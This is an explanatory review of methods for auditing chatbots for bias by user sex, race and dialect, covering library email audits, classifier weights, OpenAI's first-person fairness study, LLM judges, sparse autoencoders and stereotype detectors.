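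The result for sex is more informative because there is good evidence that these models can infer sex from a first name. When Siddique and colleagues had GPT-4o invent characters from first names alone, an SVM identified the gender from 93.9% of the profiles. In the library audit, no classifier exceeded 50.7% on the same model's replies. Siddique and colleagues left out gender-neutral names, but that can hardly explain so large a gap. Evidently, GPT-4o associates names with a gender, but this doesn't affect which common words it uses when someone asks about a sports team.

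### What "dear" reveals

The only word that passed both filters for sex was "dear", in Llama-3.1's replies. The replies used it as a greeting, "Dear" followed by the user's name, in answer to emails that began "Dear librarian". In a list without that context, the word would look like an endearment, perhaps a patronising one. Wang and colleagues call its use a mild pattern, not discriminatory content, and readers who see the greeting in context will probably agree.

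Their odds ratio of 2,700 is far too large, however, because it is the effect of one full unit of TF-IDF, much more than a single "dear" adds to a reply. Starting from an even guess, it would make the classifier 99.96% certain that the user is a woman. The raw shares of 66.2% for women and 48.4% for men justify much less confidence. For groups of equal size

P(woman | "dear") = 66.2 / (66.2 + 48.4) ≈ 58%

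P(woman | no "dear") = 33.8 / (33.8 + 51.6) ≈ 40%

The presence of the word moves an even guess to 58%, and its absence moves it to 40%.

Another of the paper's weights shows even more clearly that a full unit is the wrong measure. In GPT-4o's replies, "dear" has a weight of +53.6 for graduate students compared with undergraduates. If a single "dear" counted as a full unit, it would multiply the odds that the user is a graduate student by about 10²³. Yet logistic regression guessed the role correctly for fewer than 30% of GPT-4o's replies.

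Based on the raw counts, a one-word rule would have beaten all three trained classifiers. Guessing "woman" if the reply contains "dear" and "man" if it doesn't would be right for 66.2% of the women and 51.6% of the men, or about 59% overall. Logistic regression reached 55.0%, and the other two classifiers about 52%.

The comparison slightly favours the rule, because whoever proposes it has seen all the replies, while the classifiers had to predict replies they hadn't trained on. But the difference in the use of "dear" is about nine times its standard error, so someone who had seen only four of the five runs would almost certainly have proposed the same rule. A more likely explanation is that the classifiers also had 119 other words, most of them uninformative about sex, and fitted some of the noise in them. TF-IDF adds more noise, because the same greeting scores higher in a short reply than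 in a long one.

So the 55.0% accuracy understates how much the replies differed. The best possible accuracy is ½ × (1 + D), where D is the gap between the groups, so an accuracy of 55% implies a gap of at least 10 percentage points. The gap for "dear" alone is nearly 18 points.

### The same replies with a shorter word list

Wang, Clark and Peña (2026), in *Equitable Intelligence in Practice*, applied the protocol again to the three smaller models, Llama-3.1, Ministral and Gemma-2, covering public libraries as well as academic ones. The paper's revised version of October 2026 presents both the academic and the public library experiments as its own, but the academic replies appear to be those of the 2025 audit. For each model, the two papers report the same number of academic replies, the same average length and the same interval around that average. Llama-3.1's replies, for example, average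 222 words, with an interval from 218 to 226. The shares of replies with "dear" agree to within 0.1 percentage points.

According to the 2025 version, every surname in the census table was equally likely to be drawn, while according to the 2026 version, common surnames were more likely. But the average reply lengths in the two papers match to the word for all three models, which would be unlikely if new names had been drawn and new replies generated. The later paper probably just corrects the description.

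If so, the academic half of the follow-up doesn't independently confirm the "dear" result, but it does show how much the findings change when researchers analyse the same text with different settings. The main change was to the word list, which used the 50 most frequent content words for every model, whereas the 2025 audit had used 120 for Llama-3.1.

| Llama-3.1, academic libraries | 2025, 120 words | 2026, 50 words |
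|---|---|---|
| Sex, logistic regression | 55.0% (significant) | 53.6% (significant) |
| Sex, neural network | 52.0% | 51.9% |
| Sex, XGBoost | 52.3% | 55.8% (significant) |
| Race, logistic regression | 18.6% (significant) | 17.2% |
| Race, XGBoost | 18.3% | 17.6% |
| Weight of "dear" | −7.91 | −5.96 |
| Replies with "dear", women and men | 66.2% and 48.4% | 66.1% and 48.4% |

The last row, the only one that describes the audited model without a classifier in between, barely changes. The significant result for race disappears, and XGBoost goes from an insignificant result for sex to being the most accurate classifier for it. A plausible reason is that a decision tree can split on whether "dear" is present, and a short list gives it fewer irrelevant words to split on.

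The change in the weight of "dear" doesn't mean that the greeting became less closely tied to women. Dividing each row by its length makes every word's score depend on how many other listed words the reply contains. Suppose "dear" has a TF-IDF of 1.56 before this step, and the reply also contains 40 other words from the long list, each with a TF-IDF of 2. The score of "dear" is then

1.56 / √(40 × 2² + 1.56²) ≈ 0.12

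If only 20 of those words are on the short list, the score rises to about 0.17. A weight of about 4.3 would then have the same effect on the odds as a weight of 6.0 in the first case. These numbers are invented, but the published weight also shrank. To match the raw counts, "dear" would need a typical score of 0.09 with the weight of −7.91, and 0.12 with −5.96.

The follow-up reports its odds ratio "per unit of TF-IDF weight" and no longer states how much the word's presence alone affects the classifier's prediction. This corrects the most misleading number in the 2025 paper. But the follow-up keeps the ln(2) filter, which has the same problem with units.

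Several smaller changes could also have affected the results. The follow-up removed function words and masked "Mrs." and "Miss" as well as "Mr." and "Ms.". It did not mask the users' own names when a reply repeated them. A first name could reveal the user's sex, but few names would be common enough to make a 50-word list. The list and the inverse document frequencies came from all the replies, including those in the test set. This leak is small and probably harmless because it doesn't involve the labels. The significance threshold was looser, at 0.0056, because there were nine tests for each attribute and setting.

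The public-library half does contain new replies. Users asked how to print, sign, scan or email a document, how to upload a résumé, or how to get back into an email account, and the models answered as librarians in 50 Californian county systems. The replies were much longer, averaging 369 words for Llama-3.1. No classifier did significantly better than chance on sex or race, and "dear" no longer passed. Llama-3.1's habit of greeting women more formally may therefore depend on the kind of question, though Wang and colleagues did not directly test the difference between the two settings.

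### Averages that hide opposite signs

Averaging across models hid the disagreement between the GPT-4o and Gemini weights for "dear" for faculty, and the 2025 paper also averages the weights for the other words and roles. The table shows three more of these averages. Positive weights point to the named role and negative ones to undergraduates. A dash means the paper lists no significant weight.

| Word and role | Llama-3.1 | Ministral | Gemma-2 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 | Gemini 2.5 | Published average |
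|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dear", graduate students | −11.1 | – | +2.1 | +53.6 | – | −15.2 | +6.0 |
| "thank", graduate students | +25.3 | −5.9 | – | – | – | +32.0 | +17.1 |
| "research", faculty | +4.7 | +8.7 | +9.8 | +7.6 | +7.1 | +32.6 | +11.7 |

The 2025 paper concludes from the first average that language models reserve "dear" for graduate students, whose in-between position calls for respect without too much distance. But that average is positive almost entirely because of GPT-4o. The association is reversed for Llama-3.1 and Gemini, so the explanation could apply to GPT-4o at most.

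The average weight for "thank" includes only three of the six models, and one of those three weights is negative. Including the other three models would pull the average towards zero. "Research" is much better supported, because its weight for faculty is positive in all six models.

Even there, the sizes of the weights are hard to compare between models. The 2025 paper describes Gemini as adapting its use of "research" most strongly, based on a weight of +32.6. But Gemini's replies averaged 427 words and Claude's 163, and Claude's word list was half as long. A single use of "research" would therefore usually score lower in a Gemini reply and need a larger weight to have the same effect. The classifiers were better at sorting Claude's replies by role, with a best accuracy of 54.4% against 42.1% for Gemini's.

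The way words occur together may also explain why "dear" and "regards" have opposite signs for all five roles in the published averages (−30.2 and +20.3 for staff, for instance). The 2025 paper infers that the models replace a formal opening with a formal closing when they write to people of higher status. That is possible, but a reply written as a letter is likely to contain both words. A classifier can then use one word to cancel the noise in the other, as in the "warm regards" example, which gives the weights opposite signs even if the models use "regards" equally often for everyone. The share of replies to each role that contain each word would distinguish the two explanations, as it did for "dear" and sex.

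### How firm is the result for race?

Both library studies conclude that the models' wording doesn't vary detectably with race, but the test behind that conclusion has little power. Each classifier had five accuracies, one per run. A t-test compares their average with chance and judges the gap by how much the five accuracies differ from one another. Five numbers give only a rough estimate of that variation, so the gap has to be large to pass, about 5.4 standard errors at the follow-up's threshold and 6.6 at the 2025 audit's. If the accuracies varied as much as they would under guessing, a classifier in the follow-up would typically need to beat chance by about four percentage points on race to pass, and by more than five on sex.

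Whether a smaller gap is significant depends on how closely the five runs happen to agree. In the follow-up, logistic regression's gap of 3.6 points for sex in Llama-3.1's academic replies was significant, but XGBoost's gap of 3.1 points for race in Ministral's public-library replies was not. Yet guessing is less likely to produce the race result than the sex result. XGBoost identified the race of about 494 out of 2,500 users, where chance predicts 417. That is 4.1 standard errors above chance, compared with 3.6 for the sex result.

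A surplus of 4.1 standard errors would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 tests, and the follow-up ran 36. This calculation isn't conclusive, because it treats the 2,500 guesses as independent, which is only approximately true in cross-validation. A more reliable check would be a permutation test, in which the researchers would shuffle the race labels, repeat the whole procedure many times, and count how often the classifier did as well as it had with the real labels. The result didn't pass the first stage of the protocol, so the researchers didn't go on to the second stage, which would have looked for the words behind it.

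The same doubts apply in reverse to the one significant result for race in the 2025 audit. The interval reported with the 18.6% runs from 17.6% to 19.6%, which implies a p-value of about 0.006, above the paper's own threshold of 0.0028. It is therefore not very surprising that the result disappeared in the follow-up.

All these differences are small. An accuracy of 19.8% is close to 16.7%, and even if the effect is real, it might amount to a few extra words. But the library studies could easily have missed a difference that small.

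### How much a name gives away

The choice of names may have hidden some differences. The library studies drew first names from national records of baby names, separately for each sex but without regard to race, so only the surname indicated race, and often weakly. The program drew a surname and then assigned it a race according to that surname's racial proportions in the census. A John Wang could therefore count as white or Black, although 95.2% of people called Wang are Asian. One of the six groups was "Two or More Races", which few surnames indicate.

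A model can treat Black users differently because of their race only if it can tell from their names that they are Black. If it can't, classifier accuracy near chance shows only that the names were a weak signal of race. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that models may not associate names with the same groups as human readers do. A simple check would be to show the audited model only the names and ask it to guess each user's race. If it guessed correctly for a third of the users, the library replies could reflect race for only some of them.

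Siddique and colleagues instead picked names typical of one group. Such names are better for testing whether a model discriminates once it recognises an identity, while names drawn from the population are better for estimating what actual users would experience, since many users have names that reveal little about their identity. An audit could include both kinds of names and compare the results.

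The follow-up also analysed sex and race separately. If a model greeted Black women more formally than Black men but white women less formally than white men, these effects could cancel out when all women were compared with all men. Each of the 12 combinations had only about 208 replies per model and setting, and Wang and colleagues say studying combined identities would need a larger design.

### Stating the identity outright

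A stated identity is a much stronger signal than a name. In *Whose Journey Matters?*, Ren, Xu and colleagues (2024) applied similar classifiers to travel advice from Gemma-2 9B and two Llama 3 models. Each request asked for help with attractions, accommodation or restaurants in New York, Chicago, Miami or Los Angeles, then listed details about the traveller, including ethnicity, gender, age, education, income, budget and travel experience. The classifiers predicted both ethnicity and gender better than chance, and Ren and colleagues interpret the most influential features as evidence of stereotyping.

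Both studies tested Gemma-2 9B, and in the library audit no classifier could reliably predict the race or sex of its users. The labels are not the only possible cause of the contrast. Travel advice, unlike a city's population, depends on taste, and a traveller who lists their ethnicity under "my details" seems to want the model to use it. If the model recommends a museum of African American history to an African American visitor, it may be stereotyping or it may be answering the request as written. Keeping the travel questions and replacing the labels with names would test how much the labels matter.

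The travel audit shows that a list of influential features can reveal problems more serious than differences in style. Some of the features were hallucinations, plausible details that the model had made up, and these were more common in the recommendations for minority groups. If an influential word is the name of a restaurant that doesn't exist, someone might try to go there, which matters much more than the word's weight.

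Names don't always lead to milder results than labels. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025), language models wrote self-descriptions and social media profiles as people from different demographic groups, and a language model then guessed the group with over 90% accuracy. For two OLMo-2 models, using names and presenting the prompt as an interview reduced the disparities between groups on the other measures of the texts, but did not significantly change the disparities in accuracy. Results for the other models were mixed. The near-chance results of the library audits are therefore probably due in large part to the task, in which the model answers a person instead of writing as one.

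### Dialect as a signal

People also reveal who they are by the way they write. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke, 2025) points out that chatbot users may never mention their identity but cannot avoid writing in some dialect. The library emails were all in formal standard English, so the effect of dialect could not be tested with them.

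There is reason to think the result would have been different. In the best-known experiment, summarised by Harvey and colleagues, Hofmann and colleagues gave five language models pairs of tweets, one in African American English and one in standard American English, and asked them to judge the writers. The models linked African American English with more negative adjectives, less prestigious jobs and greater criminality. According to the library follow-up, the same research found that models expressed positive views of African Americans when the prompt named the race. A model can therefore seem unbiased towards a group named in the prompt and still judge people harshly for writing like members of that group.

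Dialect is a harder signal to test than a name because it changes the whole request. The tweets in Hofmann and colleagues' experiment came from a dataset in which crd-workers had "translated" African American English into standard English. The workers had instructions to expand acronyms, correct punctuation and remove emoticons, so the standard versions were also more formal. They also removed swear words that they were supposed to keep. Harvey and colleagues searched the dataset for common swear words and found more in the original than in the translation in over 10% of pairs. Since toxic prompts tend to produce toxic replies, some of the apparent prejudice against the dialect may be a reaction to swearing.

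A group classifier would also have trouble because chatbots often repeat the user's words. If a user writes "finna" and the reply quotes it, the classifier can identify the dialect from the quotation even if both groups get the same help. Masking works less well here than it does for "Mr." and "Ms.", because a dialect differs in grammar as well as vocabulary.

Harvey and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring the quality of replies instead of their wording. They generate questions with the same meaning in several dialects rather than using old tweets that were never addressed to a chatbot. When they tested Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, it gave lower-quality answers to questions in minoritized dialects of English, and typing errors made the disparity worse. In another study they describe, Fleisig and colleagues asked native speakers of ten varieties of English to judge replies from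 GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The speakers found more stereotyping, demeaning content and condescension in the replies to minoritized dialects.

A classifier trained on 50 common words could miss such differences. One user might get the right population figure and another the wrong one in otherwise identical emails, and the scores for "dear", "census" and "research" would be the same. Wang and colleagues therefore call their protocol a "necessary first screen", not proof of equal service. "Necessary" is a little strong, since a model could word its replies differently for different users and still help them equally well. Researchers studying human librarians have long judged replies by how complete, helpful and courteous they are, and an audit of a language model could score the same replies on those qualities before comparing them by name.

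## Evidence from real conversations, and cues described in sentences

An audit that uses emails written for the purpose covers only the requests its designers thought of. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, instead used requests that people had sent to ChatGPT. They define "first-person" fairness as fairness towards the person using the chatbot, as opposed to, say, job applicants whom an employer uses it to rank.

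At the time, ChatGPT had access to a user's name in about 15% of chats. It could get the name from its Memory feature, which keeps facts from earlier chats, or from Custom Instructions, a note that users write about themselves. The researchers could therefore take an old request, store a different name and generate a new reply.

### The same request under another name

The collection held 1.1 million English requests from paying users, sent between late 2023 and early January 2024. Eloundou and colleagues used only the first message of each chat, because a different first reply might have changed what the user wrote next. GPT-4o sorted the requests into 66 tasks, such as writing a cover letter or debugging code, in nine domains. These tasks covered about 30% of what people asked for, so the researchers also drew a random sample of 100,000 requests of every kind.

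They used 30 common names to compare women and men, and another 320 to compare Asian, Black, Hispanic and white users of each gender. Six OpenAI models, all now more than two years old, generated the replies, and GPT-4o then judged them. Its ratings of GPT-4o mini's replies on nine criteria, including accuracy and clarity, showed no significant difference in quality by gender or race.

Some replies changed with the name. One user had asked ChatGPT to "suggest 5 simple projects for ece", which could mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. ChatGPT suggested education projects 5% of the time when the user was named Anthony and about half the time when the user was named Ashley. When the researchers replaced "5" with "some", the difference disappeared. An audit that used a single invented request could have found a large bias or none, depending on that word.

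### How often the replies were stereotyped

Even if names made no difference, Ashley would sometimes get education projects while Anthony got engineering ones. Eloundou and colleagues therefore counted the pairs that fitted a harmful stereotype and subtracted the pairs that fitted it in reverse. If a share p_A of one group's replies are of the stereotyped kind, and a share p_B of the other's, the net rate is

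p_A × (1 − p_B) − p_B × (1 − p_A) = p_A − p_B

If the judge always counts such a pair as harmful, the net rate for Ashley and Anthony is the difference between the two shares, 47.5% − 2.5% = 45%. Monroe and colleagues recommended the same direct comparison for words, using word counts instead of a judge's verdicts.

When the researchers told GPT-4o, the judge, which group got each reply, it labeled nearly any difference a harmful stereotype, often even after they had swapped the groups. They then hid the groups and asked which reply a woman would stereotypically get, and whether giving it to her would be harmful. They also showed each pair in both orders and used the lower of the two probabilities.

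On random requests, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for all six models. The rate was highest for writing stories, where GPT-3.5 Turbo exceeded 2%. The other five models stayed below 1% on every task. Rates for race were generally lower than for gender, except for travel, largely because the model tended to match restaurants to the apparent ethnicity of the user's name.

A few requests could show strong bias even when the average is below 0.1%. If one request in 450 behaved like the one about "ece" and the rest showed no effect, the average would be 0.1%.

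Across tasks, GPT-4o mini's rates were about twice as high when ChatGPT received the name through Memory as when it received it through Custom Instructions, possibly because Custom Instructions come with a hidden message to the model stating that the user's profile is irrelevant to 99% of requests. Gender stereotypes were most common with white names and least common with Asian ones. This could mean that the model treats Asian women and men more alike, or only that names such as Jin and Han indicate gender less clearly.

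Eloundou and colleagues also measured the effect of reinforcement learning, a late stage of training that steers a model towards preferred replies. They compared four models before and after this stage, on 18 tasks and a random sample of chats. Rates fell to 8% of their earlier level for GPT-4o mini and 37% for GPT-4 Turbo, with the other two models in between. Other measures taken at the same stage may have contributed to the drop.

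Part of the improvement may come from the final models' greater knowledge, which would make them less likely to base an answer on the user's name. For the prompt "What is 44:4", the earlier GPT-4o mini gave Melissa an answer about a ratio of adults to infants and Anthony one about genetic algorithms. The final version gave both the answer that 44 divided by 4 is 11.

### From pairs of replies to a list of differences

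The stereotype rate shows how often the judge objects, but says little about how the replies differ. For that, Eloundou and colleagues developed a procedure that produces short descriptions instead of words:

1. The judge reads seven requests, each with one reply for each group. The replies carry only the labels "Model A" and "Model B". The judge lists differences that occur more than once, in at most six words each. The researchers repeat this with many random sets of requests.
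2. The judge turns the differences into questions, such as "Which model uses simpler language?", and removes near-duplicates.
3. For every pair of replies, the judge answers each question with A, B or "not clear". It sees each pair in both orders.
4. The researchers calculate how often the judge chose each group's reply, counting an unclear answer as half for each. They keep a feature if the share differs significantly from 50% after a Bonferroni correction for the number of questions.

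For GPT-4o mini on random requests, the judge chose the reply under a woman's name as simpler in 52.1% of pairs and as more concise in 51.3%. Replies under men's names more often included extra context (51.4%) and, in code, more error handling (50.9%). The differences were sometimes larger within a task, as in career advice, where replies under women's names had the friendlier tone in 53.5% of pairs. Stories written under women's names more often had a main character with female pronouns.

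Differences by race were smaller. For instance, replies under Asian names were more formal than those under white names in 50.9% of pairs, and no feature distinguished Black from white names in the published run. The exact list of features varies. In the 2025 conference version of *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, the top feature for women is "general and layman-friendly language", at 53%.

These shares can be read as classifier accuracies. Someone who guessed that the simpler reply in each pair went to the woman, and guessed at random when it wasn't clear which was simpler, would be right 52.1% of the time. Nobody would notice so small a difference in their own chats. It was detectable here because 100,000 pairs give a standard error of at most 0.16 percentage points. With 2,500 pairs, the number of replies per model in the library audits, the standard error would be one point and the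 difference could easily be mistaken for chance.

This result would be hard to express as a word list, because simpler language may involve small changes in thousands of words. Descriptions can also cover tone, level of detail and who the hero of a story is. The procedure also avoids suppressors, as do the direct comparisons of traits in stories.

It does have a version of the problem with synonyms. Simpler replies are often also shorter, more concise and less formal, so a long list of features could reflect one difference in length. Counting the words in each reply would quickly show whether it does. Some features can be checked without a judge. For example, one of the differences in favour of men's names was that the code "uses the extend function more frequently", which anyone with the replies could check by searching for "extend".

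### Whether people agree with the judge

Eloundou and colleagues recruited 454 people to rate pairs of replies to requests from public collections of chats, with about 50 pairs for each comparison. The table shows the correlation between the judge's ratings and the average human rating, where 1 is perfect agreement in pattern and 0 is none. The last column gives the result when Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta, replaced GPT-4o as the judge.

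| What people and the judge rated | Correlation, GPT-4o | Same direction, GPT-4o | Correlation, Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful gender stereotype | 0.86 | 90% | 0.82 |
| Harmful stereotype, Asian and white names | 0.75 | 68% | 0.77 |
| Harmful stereotype, Black and white names | 0.67 | 74% | 0.66 |
| Harmful stereotype, Hispanic and white names | 0.34 | 42% | 0.69 |
| Which reply uses simpler language | 0.48 | 58% | – |
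| Which reply uses more technical terms | 0.67 | 76% | – |

Agreement with people was close for gender and weaker for almost everything else. The researchers conclude that judges from other developers did not agree substantially better with people, but for Hispanic names Llama's correlation was twice as high. The result for simpler language matters most for the list of differences because that feature was at the top. The researchers describe that part of the study as a proof of concept and expect human ratings would be even closer to 50%.

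The check for gender is reassuring about the pairs it covered, which the researchers chose to span the full range of the judge's ratings. It is much weaker evidence for the rate below 0.1%, because that figure depends mostly on the huge majority of pairs in which the judge found no stereotype. If people would have found a stereotype in just one of every 200 such pairs, with few disagreements in the reverse direction, the true rate would be at least five times as high, and a sample of 50 pairs can't rule that out.

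The judge also flagged stereotypes where people didn't. When asked for the fastest man alive, ChatGPT named the comic-book hero the Flash to a user called Holly and the Jamaican sprinter Usain Bolt to one called Khadijah. GPT-4o rated this as a harmful racial stereotype with a score of 0.88 out of 1, while the average human score was −0.04. Presumably GPT-4o connected a Black athlete with a Black user's name, which it could do whether or not ChatGPT had made the same connection.

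Pan and colleagues' study of stories ran the same risk by using a model to extract the characters' traits. A word count doesn't depend on what anyone believes about a group. Hiding the groups helps only if the replies don't reveal them. The researchers masked users' names and removed requests that gave away gender or race, but the replies could still contain pronouns. GPT-4o gave a score of 0.94 to two nearly identical biographies of a book lover, one with "her" for Kimberly and one with "his" for James, while people gave them 0.10.

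In recommendation letters, the replies under women's names stood out for female pronouns (53.1% of pairs) and a personal tone (52.7%). The letters may actually be more personal, or GPT-4o may have judged them more personal because they contained "she". Swapping the pronouns and asking GPT-4o again would distinguish between the two explanations.

### Language models that explain how two collections differ

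The procedure follows the pattern of an earlier system, which Zhong, Snell and colleagues presented in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (2022). GPT-3 reads five texts from each of two collections and proposes a description of the difference, then repeats this with other samples until it has 60 descriptions. Five texts are too few to represent a whole collection reliably, so a second model tests each description on 400 random pairs of texts, one from each collection. Each description works as a one-sentence classifier, scored by the share of pairs in which it fits the text from the collection it is meant to describe better than it fits the other text. The system keeps the five descriptions with the highest scores.

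Zhong and colleagues tested the system on 54 pairs of collections that people had already described. For 76% of them, at least one of the system's five descriptions had the same or nearly the same meaning as a human one. With a smaller version of GPT-3, the system reached 61%, but only 7% without the special training and the second model, which checks the proposals.

In seven of the 13 failures, the best description was highly correlated with the right answer but meant something else. The researchers give the example of describing texts about an earthquake as texts about people who need shelter. A fluent sentence, like a single word, can correlate with the real difference between texts without describing it.

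Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, added a goal, such as comparing the side effects of two drugs. They assembled 675 problems, including one that compares student reviews of male and female lecturers. They define the validity of a description h as

V(h) = average of T(h, x) in collection A − average of T(h, x) in collection B

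where T(h, x) is how certain people are, from 0 to 1, that h is true of text x. They average the answers of three crowd-workers and use texts that the system hasn't seen. If "mentions family" is clearly true of 30% of one collection and 20% of the other, its validity is 0.1. Giving the system the goal made its proposals relevant 31% more often. On artificial problems with known answers, it was right 12% more often.

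In an audit, that gain comes with a risk of biased proposals. The goal includes an account of how the texts were collected, so a model asked to find bias would be told which replies were for women and could propose differences based on its prior associations rather than on the replies. The validity check removes false proposals, unless the model doing the checking has the same associations, but it can't add differences that the first model didn't propose. Zhong and colleagues warn that their system finds correlations, not causes, and could reinforce biases if people misuse it. Assigning names at random addresses the problem of causation but not the risk of misuse.

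### Sparse autoencoders

Another approach finds the features before any language model describes them. Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, call theirs HypotheSAEs. It starts from an embedding of each text, whose 1,536 numbers mean little individually. A sparse autoencoder is a neural network that learns to rebuild each embedding from a few active features:

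z = ReLU(TopK(W₁(e − b₀) + b₁))

ê = W₂z + b₂

Here e is the embedding, z is the list of features and ê is the rebuilt embedding. TopK keeps only the k largest values, and ReLU sets any negative ones to zero. Training adjusts the W's and b's to make ê as close as possible to e. Because only a few features can be active in each text, they tend to correspond to recognisable ideas, such as a question addressed to the reader.

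A regression with an L1 penalty then selects the features that best predict a label, such as a speaker's party. Finally, GPT-4o compares texts where a feature is strongly active with texts where it is weakly active and describes the difference. In an audit, the label would be the group named or signalled in the prompt. GPT-4o wouldn't need to see which replies belonged to which group, so it would have less opportunity to supply a stereotype than a model that compares replies for women with replies for men.

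The description may fit the feature badly, and Movva and colleagues prove a limit on the damage. Let S be the difference in the average label between texts with and without a feature or concept. Then

S(description) ≥ S(feature) − δ

δ = (1 − the lower of precision and recall) / (the lower share of texts without the feature or without the concept)

Precision and recall measure how well the description and the feature pick out the same texts. Suppose a feature is active in 10% of job references, and 77% of those are for women, compared with 47% of the others, so S is 0.30. If the description also applies to 10% of the references, and precision and recall are both 0.9, δ is 0.1 / 0.9, or about 0.11. The described concept must therefore separate the references by at least 0.30 − 0.11 = 0.19. If precision and recall are only 0.7, δ is 0.33, which is larger than S, so the bound no longer guarantees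 any separation.

Movva and colleagues generated 20 descriptions each for collections of news headlines, restaurant reviews and speeches in the US Congress. Forty-five of the 60 descriptions significantly predicted the label in new texts, compared with 20 to 24 for each of three other methods. On the speeches, a regression on a list of 300 phrases from an earlier study had an AUC of 0.61. (AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random text from one group above a random text from the other, so 0.5 is chance.) Adding 33 of the new descriptions raised the AUC to 0.74.

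The descriptions were also easier to interpret. The earlier study had linked the phrase "oil companies" with Democrats, but the phrase alone doesn't show what Democrats said about them. The corresponding description was that the speech criticizes oil companies or the industry's practices.

However, the significance test is a regression on all 20 descriptions, so it has the same weakness as a classifier's weights. One significant description for Republicans was "discusses economic growth", although the Republican share was only 0.01 higher among speeches that fit the description than among those that didn't. Another was the phrase "I ask unanimous consent", which probably reflects Republican control of Congress in 2005–07 more than Republican ideas.

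The features themselves may also change: *FaithfulSAE* (2025) reports that retraining a sparse autoencoder from a different random start often produces a different set. It would be sensible to repeat the training and keep the differences that recur. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) proposes taking account of other variables when selecting features, which an audit could use to compare replies within each task.

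*Position*, by Peng, Movva and colleagues, argues that sparse autoencoders are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to acting on known ones, and lists fairness and auditing among the possible uses. A test in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) supports the claim about discovery. The researchers hid a few texts with unusual combinations, such as economics with conservative views, among 990 ordinary ones. The autoencoder method found the combinations, while a language model that read the texts could miss them when the order of the texts changed. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) combines this kind of search with statistical tests of many concepts at once. An audit would need such tests as much as a word list does.

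### Who has the conversations

Most researchers can run these methods on replies they generate themselves, but they can't repeat the main ChatGPT study because the requests are private. OpenAI chose the sample, generated the replies with its own models and judged them with another of its models. Using a model as the judge did mean that fewer people had to read private chats, and the human raters saw only public ones.

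Eloundou and colleagues published enough for others to try something similar. Other researchers can take real requests from two public collections of chats, LMSYS and WildChat, and use the published system messages to imitate Custom Instructions. They can't reproduce Memory exactly, which matters because Memory had the higher rates of stereotyping. The choice of judge is a smaller obstacle, at least for gender, since Llama and Claude models agreed with people almost as well as GPT-4o did.

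Even for the private chats, the study generated replies to every request under both women's and men's names, regardless of who had sent it, so it could not detect differences that arise because groups ask about different things or write differently. A company could compare the replies its actual users received, but without randomly assigned names, a difference in the replies might only reflect a difference in the requests.

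## Tests of whether a cue comes from the classifier

GPT-4o, used as a judge, flagged a racial stereotype in the reply about Usain Bolt that people did not see. Text classifiers can also introduce their own cues into an audit, and the clearest cases involve bias detectors.

### What bias detectors learn

In 2018, Dixon and colleagues described a toxicity classifier, trained on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, that gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences containing the word "gay". The word was more common in the toxic training comments than in the others, so the classifier learned to associate it with toxicity. Two years later, Kennedy and colleagues used word-level explanations to find the same problem in hate-speech classifiers. They reduced it by penalising the classifiers during training for relying on the names of groups.

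If a toxicity classifier has learned from Wikipedia comments to associate "gay" with toxicity, a list of its top words would correctly include "gay". But suppose an auditor used the classifier to compare a chatbot's replies to gay and straight users who ask about wedding venues. If the chatbot helpfully named venues that welcome gay couples, the classifier would rate those replies as more toxic, and the explanation would identify "gay" as the reason. The auditor might then accuse the chatbot of a prejudice that came from the classifier's training data.

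Recent detectors use broader training data and often come with explanations. In *HEARTS*, King, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a small neural network, ALBERT-V2, to recognise stereotypes in 57,201 English sentences. Most of the sentences come from two older collections, and GPT-4 wrote 5,334 about nationalities and LGBTQ+ people. The detector was evaluated with macro F1, which combines how many cases of each label it finds with how often it is right when it applies that label, then averages over both labels. It scored 81.5%, compared with 68.1% for GPT-4.1 without special training and 67.2% for logistic regression on TF-IDF features.

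The scores depend heavily on where the training sentences came from, as this selection shows.

| Detector and training sentences | Score on the older collections | Score on the new LGBTQ+ sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, older collections | 65.7% | 53.2% |
| Logistic regression, new LGBTQ+ sentences | 49.8% | 95.6% |
| ALBERT-V2, older collections | 79.7% | 74.7% |
| ALBERT-V2, new LGBTQ+ sentences | 60.0% | 97.3% |

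Logistic regression uses only which words occur, yet it classifies the new LGBTQ+ sentences almost perfectly after training on similar ones. On the older collections, that training was nearly useless. The classifier may have learned the vocabulary of stereotypes about LGBTQ+ people, or how GPT-4 writes when asked for a stereotype. Neither the scores nor a list of the classifier's top words can distinguish these explanations.

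King and colleagues tested the explanations on 5,060 sentences from the older collections, in which one marked word decides whether the sentence is stereotypical. LIME gave that word the largest score, positive or negative, in 64.4% of cases. This is far more often than random choice would, so the detector usually relies on the marked word. But the training sentences had the same construction, and an ordinary chatbot reply has no single word that decides whether it is stereotypical. The detector's scores also tended to be lower and more erratic on longer texts, so using it on a full-page job reference would be risky.

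When an auditor uses a detector to compare language models, its mistakes affect the comparison. If the detector catches a share s of stereotyped sentences and wrongly flags a share f of harmless ones, then

measured rate = s × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

Suppose two models both write stereotypes 25% of the time and the detector catches 80% of them. If it wrongly flags 15% of the first model's harmless sentences and 25% of the second's, perhaps because of a difference in style, the measured rates would be 31% and 39%. King and colleagues had 16 language models complete 35 neutral prompts 30 times each, and found the highest rates in Llama models and the lowest in Claude models. Labelling a few hundred sentences from each model by hand would show how much of that ranking comes from the detector's errors.

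The detector can also distort comparisons between groups. The ALBERT-V2 detector scored 96.5% on sentences about LGBTQ+ people but only 65.4% on those about gender, so it could make a model look more prejudiced against one group simply because it detects stereotypes about that group better.

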